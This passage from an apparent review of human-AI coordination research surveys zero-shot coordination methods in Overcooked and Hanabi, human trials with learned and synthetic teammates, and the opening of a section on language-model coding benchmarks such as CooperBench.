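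Different seeds don't guarantee enough variety among training partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which four agents on a 5 × 5 grid must each reach a different one of four destinations, which allows 24 possible assignments. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other runs. Plain self-play scored 990 and 77, so fictitious co-play did better with new partners but still failed to coordinate with them.

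Their own method penalises each training partner for entering certain states, so that it has to find another way to do the task. Blocking a state that the task requires, such as picking up a plate in Overcooked, would only produce useless partners. The training program therefore estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually uses the more damaging ones less often. The resulting agents scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from other runs of the same method. The second score doesn't show how they would do with an ordinary self-play partner.

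Another approach is to train partners directly to use different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh built a population one agent at a time, using a method called CoMeDi. Each new agent is rewarded for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the agents already in the population. With this reward alone, an agent can use its first few moves to find out whether it is playing with a copy, then sabotage the game if it isn't. Such an agent looks different from the others but has no useful new convention, so training with it teaches little about cooperation.

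CoMeDi uses mixed play to stop the agent from sabotaging a game when the position looks odd. Some training games begin from a position reached by a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, and from there the agent earns reward for cooperating with its copy. Sabotaging from an odd-looking position could therefore lose the agent reward, because its partner from that point on may well be a copy.

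Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured how varied such populations are. They showed eight agents the same Overcooked positions and recorded the probability that each would choose each of the six actions. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy (unpredictability) of the agents' averaged probabilities minus the average of the agents' own entropies. It is zero if all the agents behave identically. Over the five original kitchens, CoMeDi's population scored 0.429 and fictitious co-play's scored 0.309. A third method, maximum entropy population (MEP), which rewards the population for varied behaviour, scored 0.336. But a high average can hide gaps in what the partners cover. In Forced Coordination, two of the MEP agents differed by only 0.005, which made them practically duplicates.

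### Partners with preferences of their own

The fully trained partners in all these populations try to score as many points as they can, perhaps with some penalties. People may also care about things the score doesn't record. Yu and colleagues raised this objection in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In one of their kitchens, players could make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were further from the pots. Partners trained for points learned to make onion soup. An agent trained with such partners could then spoil a new partner's unfinished tomato soup by adding onions.

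Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward. The designer lists events that can happen in the game and gives each a positive or negative weight. The private reward is the weighted sum

r = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

A large negative weight on picking up dishes, for example, produces a partner that leaves the dishes to someone else. The program trains each partner with a teammate that learns the best response to it, then selects a varied set of partners for training the final agent. This method covers many more habits than searching for high scores would, but only those that the designer's list of events can express.

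### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent that has trained with many partners can still settle on one compromise for all of them. TALENTS, the agent from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, instead makes an explicit guess about its partner and acts on it. Its designers first recorded games among simulated partners and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that here compresses a player's behavior into a short code and uses the code to predict the player's next few actions. A clustering program then grouped the codes by strategy. The agent trained with partners generated from each group and was given that group's label.

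A new partner has no label, so the agent has to infer one. Before each move, the agent predicts the partner's action under each group. After the partner acts, the agent multiplies each group's weight by p^η, where p is the probability that group's prediction gave to the action and η sets the speed of learning. When η is 1, this is the same belief update as in the example of the clockwise and anticlockwise cooks. The fixed-share rule then returns a little weight to every group, and the agent plays the response it learned for the group with the most weight.

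The designers tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar partners that had hidden preferences, in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders. They compared it with GAMMA, which also generates training partners from compressed codes but doesn't sort them into strategies, and with an agent trained on the original population alone. When all three started from a population with hidden preferences, the scores were:

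| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Population alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS had a clear lead in the open kitchen but almost none over the simplest agent in the ring kitchen. It did worse in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. Its designers suggest that scoring there is almost impossible with a low-skill generated partner, so TALENTS got little feedback to learn from. The division of labour in that kitchen is also fairly obvious, so identifying the partner's strategy helps less. In a trial with 119 people, who each played four minutes with each of three agents, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents.

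Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) dropped the groups in *CooT*. Their agent uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and takes its recent games with the partner as input. They trained 36 partners with hidden preferences and, for each one, a teammate that learned the best response to it. The transformer received a record of several games between such a pair, plus a separate position, and learned to predict what the teammate would do there. Because the position didn't follow on from those games, the transformer couldn't succeed just by continuing the last one and had to use the record to work out how that partner played.

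When deployed, CooT starts with an empty record, adds each game as it ends, and keeps only the last five, while its weights stay fixed. Across five Overcooked kitchens, it averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 56.2 for HSP and 41.8 for MEP. Training the HSP agent further on games with the new partner raised its average only to 56.3, because a few games are far too little data for changing a network's weights. CooT's advantage came mainly from kitchens that need close coordination. In a ring kitchen with several recipes, it scored 46.0 compared with 29.4 for HSP, but it had no advantage in the ordinary ring kitchen.

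CooT's scores rose over roughly the first 15 games with a partner, so it is less suited to a single meeting than TALENTS, which updates after every move. CooT's performance fell when Wang and colleagues extended its record of past games beyond five, probably because the older games showed how the partner had responded to an agent that had since changed its play.

### Switching the partner

Both groups also replaced the partner without warning. In the TALENTS test, the swap came at step 1,200, halfway through the episode, and the version without the fixed-share rule did not adjust to the new partner. In an earlier paper on the same agent, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) attributed this to a bias towards the first partner that had become too strong to reverse.

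The arithmetic supports them, since a lead built up over 1,200 steps takes about as long to undo, and the episode is over by then. The test compared total rewards in the two halves, so it doesn't show how many steps the full version of TALENTS took to recover.

Wang and colleagues measured recovery time, but they changed partners between games instead of during one. They used three partners in the ring kitchen: an active one that loses reward for standing still, a still one that gains reward for standing still, and one that avoids picking up dishes. The table shows how many games CooT needed with the new partner to score as well as it would have without a switch.

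| Pair of partners | Games to recover, first to second | Games to recover, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Active and still | 6 | 5 |
| Active and dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still and dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

After a change of partner, CooT takes an average of 3.67 games to recover. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of rapid adaptation, but CooT's memory holds only five games. After five games with the new partner, it contains no games with the old one, so CooT could recover in five or six games without detecting the change. Recoveries in one or two games are better evidence, unless the old and new partners happened to need similar responses. The average also doesn't measure how many points the team lost before recovering.

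These tests are still more demanding than most. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) point out that a partner's preferences can change within an episode, but in training their partner keeps one policy from start to finish. Even the swap tests replace one fixed partner with another. A person is more likely to change gradually, and partly in response to the agent's actions.

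### Changing the kitchen

The tests so far have paired the AI with a new partner in a familiar kitchen. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of which vary only the partner. An assistant in someone's home would face an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar room at the same time.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They used a program to generate a large number of kitchens and trained a single agent by self-play across them. The agent coordinated better with new partners as well as in new kitchens, even though it had only played with itself. A likely reason is that a habit such as "always use the top pot" doesn't work in a kitchen without a top pot, so the agent has to learn something more general.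 The training takes a lot of computation. When Kang and colleagues compared methods in Overcooked, they trained this one for 3 billion steps and most of the others for 30 million.

Training agents in varied kitchens doesn't remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a foraging task in which two agents on a grid earn a reward only when both stand on the same goal, out of two. With familiar partners and familiar goal positions, every method did well. When the goals moved, agents trained in one setting by self-play or fictitious co-play failed. Agents trained by Jha's method coped with the new positions, but their scores fell when the partner was new. When both were new, they earned about half as much as the agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained with varied partners as well as varied goal positions. Moving the goals during training doesn't determine which one agents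 should choose, so agents from separate runs can still choose different goals.

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners, but standard networks did badly on the mixture. Zhang and colleagues call their method cross-environment co-play. First, they train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens, keeping early, middle and late copies of each, as in fictitious co-play. Then they freeze these copies and use them as partners to train a new agent across generated kitchens. The new agent is trained to maximize its average score over both kitchens and partners.

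The researchers tested cross-environment co-play in Overcooked on the five original kitchens, which neither their agents nor Jha's had seen in training. The other comparison agents had trained separately in each of the five. Even so, cross-environment co-play had the highest average both in cross-play and with human proxies. On another 100 unseen kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and cross-environment co-play again did better than Jha's method.

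The generator creates the 100 new kitchens by moving the onions, pots and serving areas and rotating the layout, but the rules, actions and reward stay the same. The tests therefore show that an agent can handle a rearranged kitchen, which is a form of environment shift, but they don't cover changes such as a new recipe or a broken stove.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that nobody had successfully combined the two kinds of variety before seems too strong. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) had already trained an agent on pairs of kitchens and partners chosen to be difficult for it, and the agent outperformed the baselines on five test kitchens. The paper also found that two earlier methods that picked training cases by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, did worse than random selection.

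### Predicting what happens next

The main addition in cross-environment co-play is an extra prediction task. The agent's network condenses everything it has seen in the episode into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action. Another part uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state of the kitchen. Training maximises

average score − λ × prediction error,

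where λ sets the importance of the prediction. The error is −log p, and p is the probability that the network gave to the state that actually followed.

The next state depends on both cooks. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the network has to predict whether the partner will put the onion in to predict the pot's contents correctly. To keep the error low, z must therefore contain information about both how this partner behaves and how the kitchen works. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell. A prediction task with no explicit link to coordination had also improved cross-play in Hanabi.

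They then tested whether z contained information about the partner. A simple classifier given only z could tell whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy more often than chance, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. It could not do this with the equivalent numbers from one of Jha's agents. Their agent also adapted its behavior to the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion, the top pot contains two onions and the pot on the right contains one. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearer pot on the right, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion. With a beginner, it tends to use the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

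This is better evidence of adaptation than a high average, because the same agent in the same position does different things with different partners. But z seems to capture a partner's general skill more than what that partner is about to do. Zhang and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why the prediction task helps.

Their trial with 73 people used two of the original kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person stayed in one kitchen and played a game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. The cross-environment co-play agents scored significantly higher than all the others, including four kinds that had trained in those same kitchens. People also rated them the best at adapting to the player, and found them less frustrating and less often in the way. Each pairing lasted only one short game, so the trial tests first encounters and gives little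 evidence of how a team develops. No one played in the 100 generated kitchens, where the evidence comes only from pairs of AI agents.

### What simulated partners leave out

"Unseen" partners are often similar to the training partners. In cross-play, they are agents from other training runs of the same method. Wang and colleagues drew CooT's test partners from the same pool of hidden-preference agents as its training partners, although no agent was in both sets. CooT's average score in the ring kitchen fell by 24% when they cut the number of training partners from 36 to 12, which suggests that it depends on having trained with similar partners. The TALENTS paper likewise acknowledges that its method is expected to work only with teammates who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

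Human proxies are trained on recorded human play, but they are crude imitations of people. Zhang and colleagues trained their test proxies on five recorded games per kitchen, and on only three in Forced Coordination. These proxies are small networks that choose each action from the current position, with no memory of earlier moves. A person who keeps bumping into an agent will learn to walk around it, but a proxy like this will keep making the same mistake. Testing with it can therefore make a rigid agent look worse than it would be with people. It also can't produce the failure in which both partners change their strategy at once and still fail to coordinate.

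In the CooT experiments, Wang and colleagues tested four agents in the ring kitchen with both simulated partners and people. The agents were CooT, HSP, MEP and one that used behaviour cloning to copy the best-response teammates. Each of the 36 people played eight rounds with every agent.

| Agent | Average score with simulated partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
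| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 |

CooT, HSP and MEP performed too similarly in simulation to rank, but with people CooT did much better than the others and HSP did worst. Someone choosing an agent from the simulation results alone could reasonably have picked HSP. Its simulation results may have been better because the simulated partners had the kind of hidden preferences it trains for. Behaviour cloning was clearly the worst with simulated partners but did about as well as MEP with people.

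## Experiments with people and trained agents in games and simulators

The experiment that introduced the five Overcooked kitchens showed a mismatch between simulated partners and people. Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with a simulated stand-in for a human player, and then with real people. With the simulated partner, agents trained without human data did far worse than agents trained with it. The difference was smaller with real people, and the researchers think this is because people learned to work around a bad partner.

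### Sixty people in five kitchens

To build the proxies, Carroll and colleagues recorded games played by pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each pair played for about 1,200 time steps. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, the researchers had 12 to 17 left per kitchen. They split these at random into two groups and trained a proxy on each by behaviour cloning. They used one proxy as a training partner and kept the other out of training to stand in for a stranger.

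They compared an ordinary self-play agent with three others:

- The population agent learned in a group of three that played with each other. After each round of training, a copy of the best agent, with altered training settings, replaced the worst.
- The human-aware agent learned with the first proxy as its partner. In four of the kitchens it began with self-play and moved over gradually, because agents that started with a competent proxy tended to let it do the cooking.
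- The imitation agent was the first proxy itself.

With the second proxy, the self-play and population agents struggled to match even the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did much better. The researchers also trained an agent with the second proxy to estimate how well any agent could do with that partner. It scored far above the self-play agent, so the proxy's poor cooking can't fully explain the self-play agent's low scores.

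A planning program had similar trouble in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. It worked out near-optimal moves for both cooks, took its own first step, then planned again. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed an optimal partner and the proxy was much slower. Giving the planner an exact model of the proxy fixed this. When the planner used the other proxy as its model, the pair got stuck in loops, partly because both players had to choose their actions without randomness.

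Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people and paired each with a self-play, population or human-aware agent. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, for 400 time steps each. Average reward depended on the kind of agent (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the agents were equally good. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person paired with the human-aware agent outscored two people.

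The human-aware agent clearly outperformed its rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The researchers suspect that the human model caused problems in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the first proxy predicted people very poorly, so the agent had trained for the wrong partner. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the training itself went badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

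The statistics are weaker than they look. The researchers removed 41 games. Some were broken, and in many the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), although the advantage over the population agent remained significant. The test also treated games by the same person as independent. Such games tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

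The best evidence about adaptability in this experiment comes from watching the games, though Carroll and colleagues call their interpretation speculation. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected all movement to go in one direction around the ring for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. When the human-aware agent was taking a dish to a pot, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

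If people were learning to step aside, the self-play agent's score with them was partly due to their adapting to it. The human-aware agent needed less of this help. It also had no practice with a partner who learns, because the partner it trained with did not learn.

### A partner people disliked

A shared score doesn't show which partner adapted to the other, or whether people would choose the same partner again. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) measured both scores and opinions. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. One was SmartBot, a program of handwritten rules that follows common human conventions. The other was the other-play agent with card prediction, which had scored best with agents from other training runs in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

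The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .709). Participants still preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only question on which they had no clear preference. Some of the low workload with the learned agent came from people who had become frustrated and stopped trying to work with it. One of them complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

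With 29 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the agents played equally well. But even an individual's preference could differ sharply from their scores. The three people who reached 24 points out of 25 with the learned agent all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

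The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent lower than the 10 less experienced players did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, and that they lose this advantage with a partner whose play they can't read. Other-play also assumes that partners have prepared to play with strangers, whereas human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

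A larger trial suggests that people do not dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents from a set of eight. The analysis excluded the first game with each agent. Agents trained by off-belief learning, the method that starts from play without conventions, received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The other-play agent and SmartBot received comparable ratings, whereas participants in the 2021 trial clearly preferred SmartBot. A difference in participants' experience may explain this, since novices in the earlier trial had rated the two alike.

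The larger trial also tested which properties of an agent correlate with good ratings. The correlations below exclude an agent that moved at random, because it would dominate the results. A correlation of 1 or −1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

| Property of the agent | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
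| Score with other runs of its method (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05, not significant |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card already known to be playable | −0.20 |

The score a person achieved with an agent explains about 4% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), and cross-play with unrelated agents explains almost none. The figures for agents' own properties are rough because they are based on only seven agents.

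Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable 43% of the time. Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should penalise moves that look irrational to a person, as well as reward high scores. They estimate that an agent loses 9 points on a 35-point scale for each percentage-point increase in how often it discards playable cards. But the agents in the analysis differed by at most half a percentage point in how often they did this, so the estimate extends well beyond the data.

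Other researchers are working on better questionnaires for aspects of cooperation that the score doesn't measure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on 409 participants, of whom 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### Changing only the agent's speed

An agent can make sensible moves and still be a poor partner if it makes them at the wrong time. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this in Overcooked, using the same self-play policy in two studies. In the first study, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals sampled from games between people.

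The researchers recruited 436 people through Mechanical Turk, and each played 20 episodes. Excluding people who had missing data or never did a relevant job, such as placing an onion, left 62 human pairs, 91 people with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one. The researchers then divided the average number of soups that mixed teams delivered by the number for human pairs or agent pairs, whichever was higher. A result above 1 would mean mixed teams beat both.

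| | Agent at its own speed | Agent at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People playing with the agent | 91 | 85 |
| Mixed teams' deliveries relative to the best other pairs | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within mixed teams | 1.27 | 1.39 |

Mixed teams came last in both studies. With the slowed agent, they still delivered significantly fewer soups than human pairs (p = .04) and agent pairs (p = .03). The rise in the ratio from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates how much slowing the agent helped, because the change also slowed the agent pairs, which were the benchmark in the first study. The ratios don't show how many more soups the mixed teams delivered.

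The division of work gives clearer evidence of a change. People did more of every job than the fast agent. The slowed agent concentrated on onions, and people did more of the plating. If the balance score divides the team's total by the larger individual contribution, as the formula for deliveries suggests, the busier partner's share fell from roughly 79% to 72%. This change was significant but not large. Some of the difference could come from who took part, because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

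The fast agent had trained with a partner who acted as often as it did, so a person's slower timing was a partner shift in itself, regardless of strategy. When a person pauses to think, the agent receives the same inputs as if its partner had decided to do nothing, frame after frame. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's training did not include human timing and suggest training with partners of different speeds.

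*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes simulated partners with limited reactions and perception for a game in which two players land a spacecraft, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. These partners take around 140 to 190 milliseconds to react, need a further pause before the next action and miss small changes in speed or tilt. Agents trained with 45 of them matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play. The researchers have designed a trial with people but have not yet reported one, so we don't yet know whether training with these delays helps agents work with people.

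### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Other experiments have used larger teams and longer tasks. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulator in which a crew of three flies a drone on 40-minute missions to photograph ground targets, communicating by text chat. The navigator plans the route and passes on speed and altitude limits, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer sets the camera. For each target, the navigator should first give the pilot the details. The pilot and photographer should then settle the altitude and speed, and the photographer should finally tell the others whether the picture is good.

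In some crews, the pilot was a cognitive model, a computer program built in a framework called ACT-R that imitates human memory, vision and decision-making. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) reports that the model had 2,459 if-then rules and almost 58,000 items in memory. Because it was not a neural network trained on data, its failures can't have come from too narrow a set of training partners. But its designers had to foresee what teammates would need, and a need they failed to foresee could hurt the crew much as a gap in training data would.

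Before it joined a human crew, the AI pilot scored 889 over 120 test runs with simple artificial partners, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots. Cooke and colleagues still predicted that it would do better independently than as a team player. They expected it to time its messages badly, give teammates little support and fail to adjust to differences between them.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 crews. Ten had the synthetic pilot, ten had a human novice, and in the other ten an experienced experimenter flew the drone and used a script for requesting and passing on information. The experimenter's crews did best. Crews with the synthetic pilot did as well as the novices' crews on the overall mission score, but they processed targets less efficiently and, according to Cooke, also became less efficient over time.

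Cooke attributes the inefficiency to a failure to anticipate. People in a well-coordinated crew send information before anyone asks for it, but the synthetic pilot sent fewer status updates than human pilots, and its crews had to repeat more requests. All three of the pilot's messages in Cooke's sample chat log are questions. A photographer who has to ask for the altitude can still take the picture, but later, which may be why the problem didn't show up in the mission score.

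The researchers also measured how rigidly each crew coordinated. They used the timing of the three steps at each target to calculate a coordination score, then plotted each score together with two later ones as a point in three-dimensional space. A crew's missions trace a path through this space. To measure stability, one finds places where the path passes close to an earlier part of itself, then checks whether the two stretches stay close. If they start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after n steps is roughly

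d₀ × e^(λn),

where λ is called the largest Lyapunov exponent. When λ is negative, a disturbance fades and the crew returns to its usual pattern. When λ is positive, small differences grow.

Cooke gives one example from each group. The crew with the synthetic pilot had a λ of −0.04, the novice's crew 0.02 and the experimenter's crew 0.05. After ten steps, a gap would shrink to 67% of its original size in the synthetic pilot's crew, but grow to 122% in the novice's and 165% in the experimenter's. On average, too, synthetic crews were more stable than the other two groups.

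A second measure, percent determinism, is based on when crew members sent messages. It is the share of repeated moments that belong to longer repeated sequences. By this measure, synthetic crews were the most predictable, novice crews the least, and the experimenter's crews in between. Cooke reports a "sweet spot" of stability for performance, which suggests that a crew does best when it has a routine but can depart from it.

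The missions in this experiment ran without breakdowns, so a fixed routine did less harm than it might have elsewhere. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* describes research on a similar three-person crew in which rigid communication worsened performance when unexpected barriers appeared. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* links poor awareness of the situation in mixed crews to artificial agents' lack of anticipation, particularly during unexpected events.

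The comparison between pilots doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the experimenter was also more skilled than the synthetic pilot. But the experimenter followed a script that required passing on information and asking for anything missing, and crews with the experimenter were less rigid than crews with the synthetic pilot. So a partner can follow explicit rules and still adjust to what teammates have or haven't done.

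A later study introduced planned failures, but its pilot was an experimenter pretending to be a program. The results therefore show how people respond to such failures but are not evidence of what a program can do. Crews overcame 65% of display failures and 64% of failures in which the pilot stopped understanding the crew. Over the missions, they got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's failures.

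### When people think their partner is a machine

People may also behave differently simply because they believe their partner is artificial. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one aspect of its movement and had only a partial view. Ten teams consisted of three participants. In another twelve, two participants worked with "Alice", an expert experimenter whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent.

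Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than all-human teams, even though Alice could already do the task and the all-human teams had a novice in that role. The gap was significant at the intermediate and hard levels but not at the easy one. People teamed with Alice used their controls more often and talked less. Their ratings of Alice for leadership, helpfulness and trust rose over three sessions, but their teams still did worse than the all-human ones.

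The experiment changed more than the label. The researchers tested the all-human teams in a first phase and recruited new people for the second, and they trained the expert to behave consistently. Her manner could have caused part of the difference. Qin and colleagues partly blame the AI's limited ability to respond to human cues, but no AI took part, so this explanation could at most apply to how the expert played the role.

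In an earlier drone-crew study that compared labels more directly, researchers told some crews that their third member was a person in another location and others that it was a synthetic agent. It was a person in both cases. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, report a preliminary observation that people ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. An agent that depends on its teammates for information would do badly if they treated it this way, however well it could adapt.

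### Who should adapt

People adjust to machines anyway, so some designers would rather make that easier than build machines that adjust to people. In an experiment with 60 participants, Flathmann and McNeese found that people actively adapted to their AI teammates even when those teammates changed, which supports their case for designing around human adaptation. But people can adjust to a partner without liking it or performing well as a team.

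One argument for making a machine predictable is that a person can learn its habits and plan around them if it always does the same thing in the same situation. A machine that keeps changing is harder to learn, and when both sides adapt at once, they can repeatedly fail to coordinate, as Alice and Bob did in the guessing game. In 2021, Siu and colleagues called for methods that make an agent's behaviour both predictable and legible, meaning that a partner can tell what the agent is trying to do. Updates with low compatibility raise the same concern over a longer period because they break users' habits.

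A small calculation shows what predictability can gain and who pays for it. Suppose a person and a machine meet head-on in a narrow kitchen and can pass only if exactly one of them gives way. The person gives way with probability h and the machine, independently, with probability m. The chance that they pass is

h(1 − m) + m(1 − h) = h + m(1 − 2h).

If a person gives way 90% of the time, a machine that never gives way gets past them in 90% of encounters. A machine that gives way half the time gets past in 50%, and one that always gives way gets past in 10%. If the person gives way only 20% of the time, the order reverses, and the machine that always gives way does best, at 80%.

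So a fixed machine suits some people and fails with others. If it never moves, a person who notices this can raise h close to 1, and the pair will rarely get stuck. That is roughly what happened in Coordination Ring. But the person then makes every concession, which the score doesn't show. A machine that estimated h could take its turn giving way to stubborn partners, as long as it didn't change its behaviour faster than they could follow.

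People can't always make up for a machine's rigidity. Even with practice, a human player in Overcooked couldn't act on every frame to keep up with the fast agent. In the drone crews, people adapted to the synthetic pilot and the whole crew became more rigid, which Cooke calls entrainment. Adapting to the machine may have made those crews less prepared for surprises. In the 73-person Overcooked trial, players found the agents they rated most adaptive less frustrating than the rest.

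Much of the dispute comes from using "predictable" in two senses. It can mean that a machine repeats the same action regardless of its partner, or that it follows a stable rule for responding to its partner. The human-aware agent in Overcooked had a fixed policy. It held its course when carrying a dish and tended to yield when carrying onions, so a person could in principle learn when it would step aside. In Hanabi, people also gave higher ratings to agents with more varied actions, although they rated the agent that moved at random lowest.

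For most shared tasks, it seems better for an agent to follow a stable rule that responds to its partner. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists both mutual predictability and coordinated adaptation among the requirements for a teammate. But the balance between predictability and adaptation depends on the task. Siu and colleagues point out that people on a manufacturing task may want a partner that does exactly the same thing every time. None of these experiments compared fixed and adaptive versions of one agent while also measuring how well people could predict it, so the evidence for preferring responsive rules is indirect.

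### Short games with paid strangers

Most of these experiments ended before a team had much time to develop. Cooke reports that all-human drone crews repeatedly needed about four 40-minute missions before their performance leveled off, even though each member had first trained individually. In the 2021 Hanabi trial, participants played three games with each agent. Their scores rose from the first set of games to the second, whichever agent came first, so they were still learning the game or its interface. People who find an agent unreadable in the third game might understand it by the thirtieth, or they might have stopped working with it by then.

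Longer experience can also have opposite effects on performance and teamwork. In a study of 39 all-human crews, Cooke and her colleagues brought people back after a break of 3 to 5 weeks or 10 to 13 weeks, some with their old crewmates and some with new ones. Performance fell in every group except the crews that stayed together and had the shorter break. Yet teamwork improved only in the crews with new members. Meeting new partners may train people to adapt, but an experiment can't detect this effect if each person meets one agent for a single session.

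Pay and recruitment affect behaviour too. Roessling and colleagues paid $3 plus 20 cents for each soup the team delivered. That gives a player little reason to learn a difficult partner's habits, and a late soup does no harm. Some people in the first Overcooked trial tried to break the agent for fun. Workers who depend on a machine have more reason to make it work but more to lose by trusting it wrongly, and they can't always stop using it after half an hour.

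Workers also have skills and routines that newcomers to the task lack. Siu and colleagues note that experts are likely to be among the first users of such systems at work, and in their Hanabi trial, experienced players disliked the learned agent more than other players did. An agent that does well with novices recruited online could therefore meet more resistance from the people it is meant to help.

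## Benchmarks in which language-model agents share a task

The game-playing agents in the earlier experiments did well with copies of themselves but badly with unfamiliar partners. Language-model agents often do badly even with copies of themselves. Developers train them mainly to work alone, so they have had little chance to develop conventions with a partner. But they can talk, so two of them can agree on a plan before starting work. Several research groups have built benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks, to measure how much this helps.

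### Two agents, two copies of the code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each task starts from the code of one of 12 open-source libraries written in Python, TypeScript, Go or Rust. Each agent receives a description of one feature to add and can't see its partner's description. It works in its own copy of the code, so it can't see its partner's edits either. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions.

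At the end, a program merges the two sets of edits. A small language model first resolves trivial clashes, such as different indentation, but the merge fails if the agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways. The merged code must then pass the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so they know the tasks are possible. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines, but in 77% of tasks the two reference solutions conflict.

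Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents with a single agent that built both features. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-30B, always pairing a model with itself. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. MiniMax-M2's pass rate fell by a similar share. The pass rates of the two Qwen models fell less, but these models also passed far fewer tasks alone.

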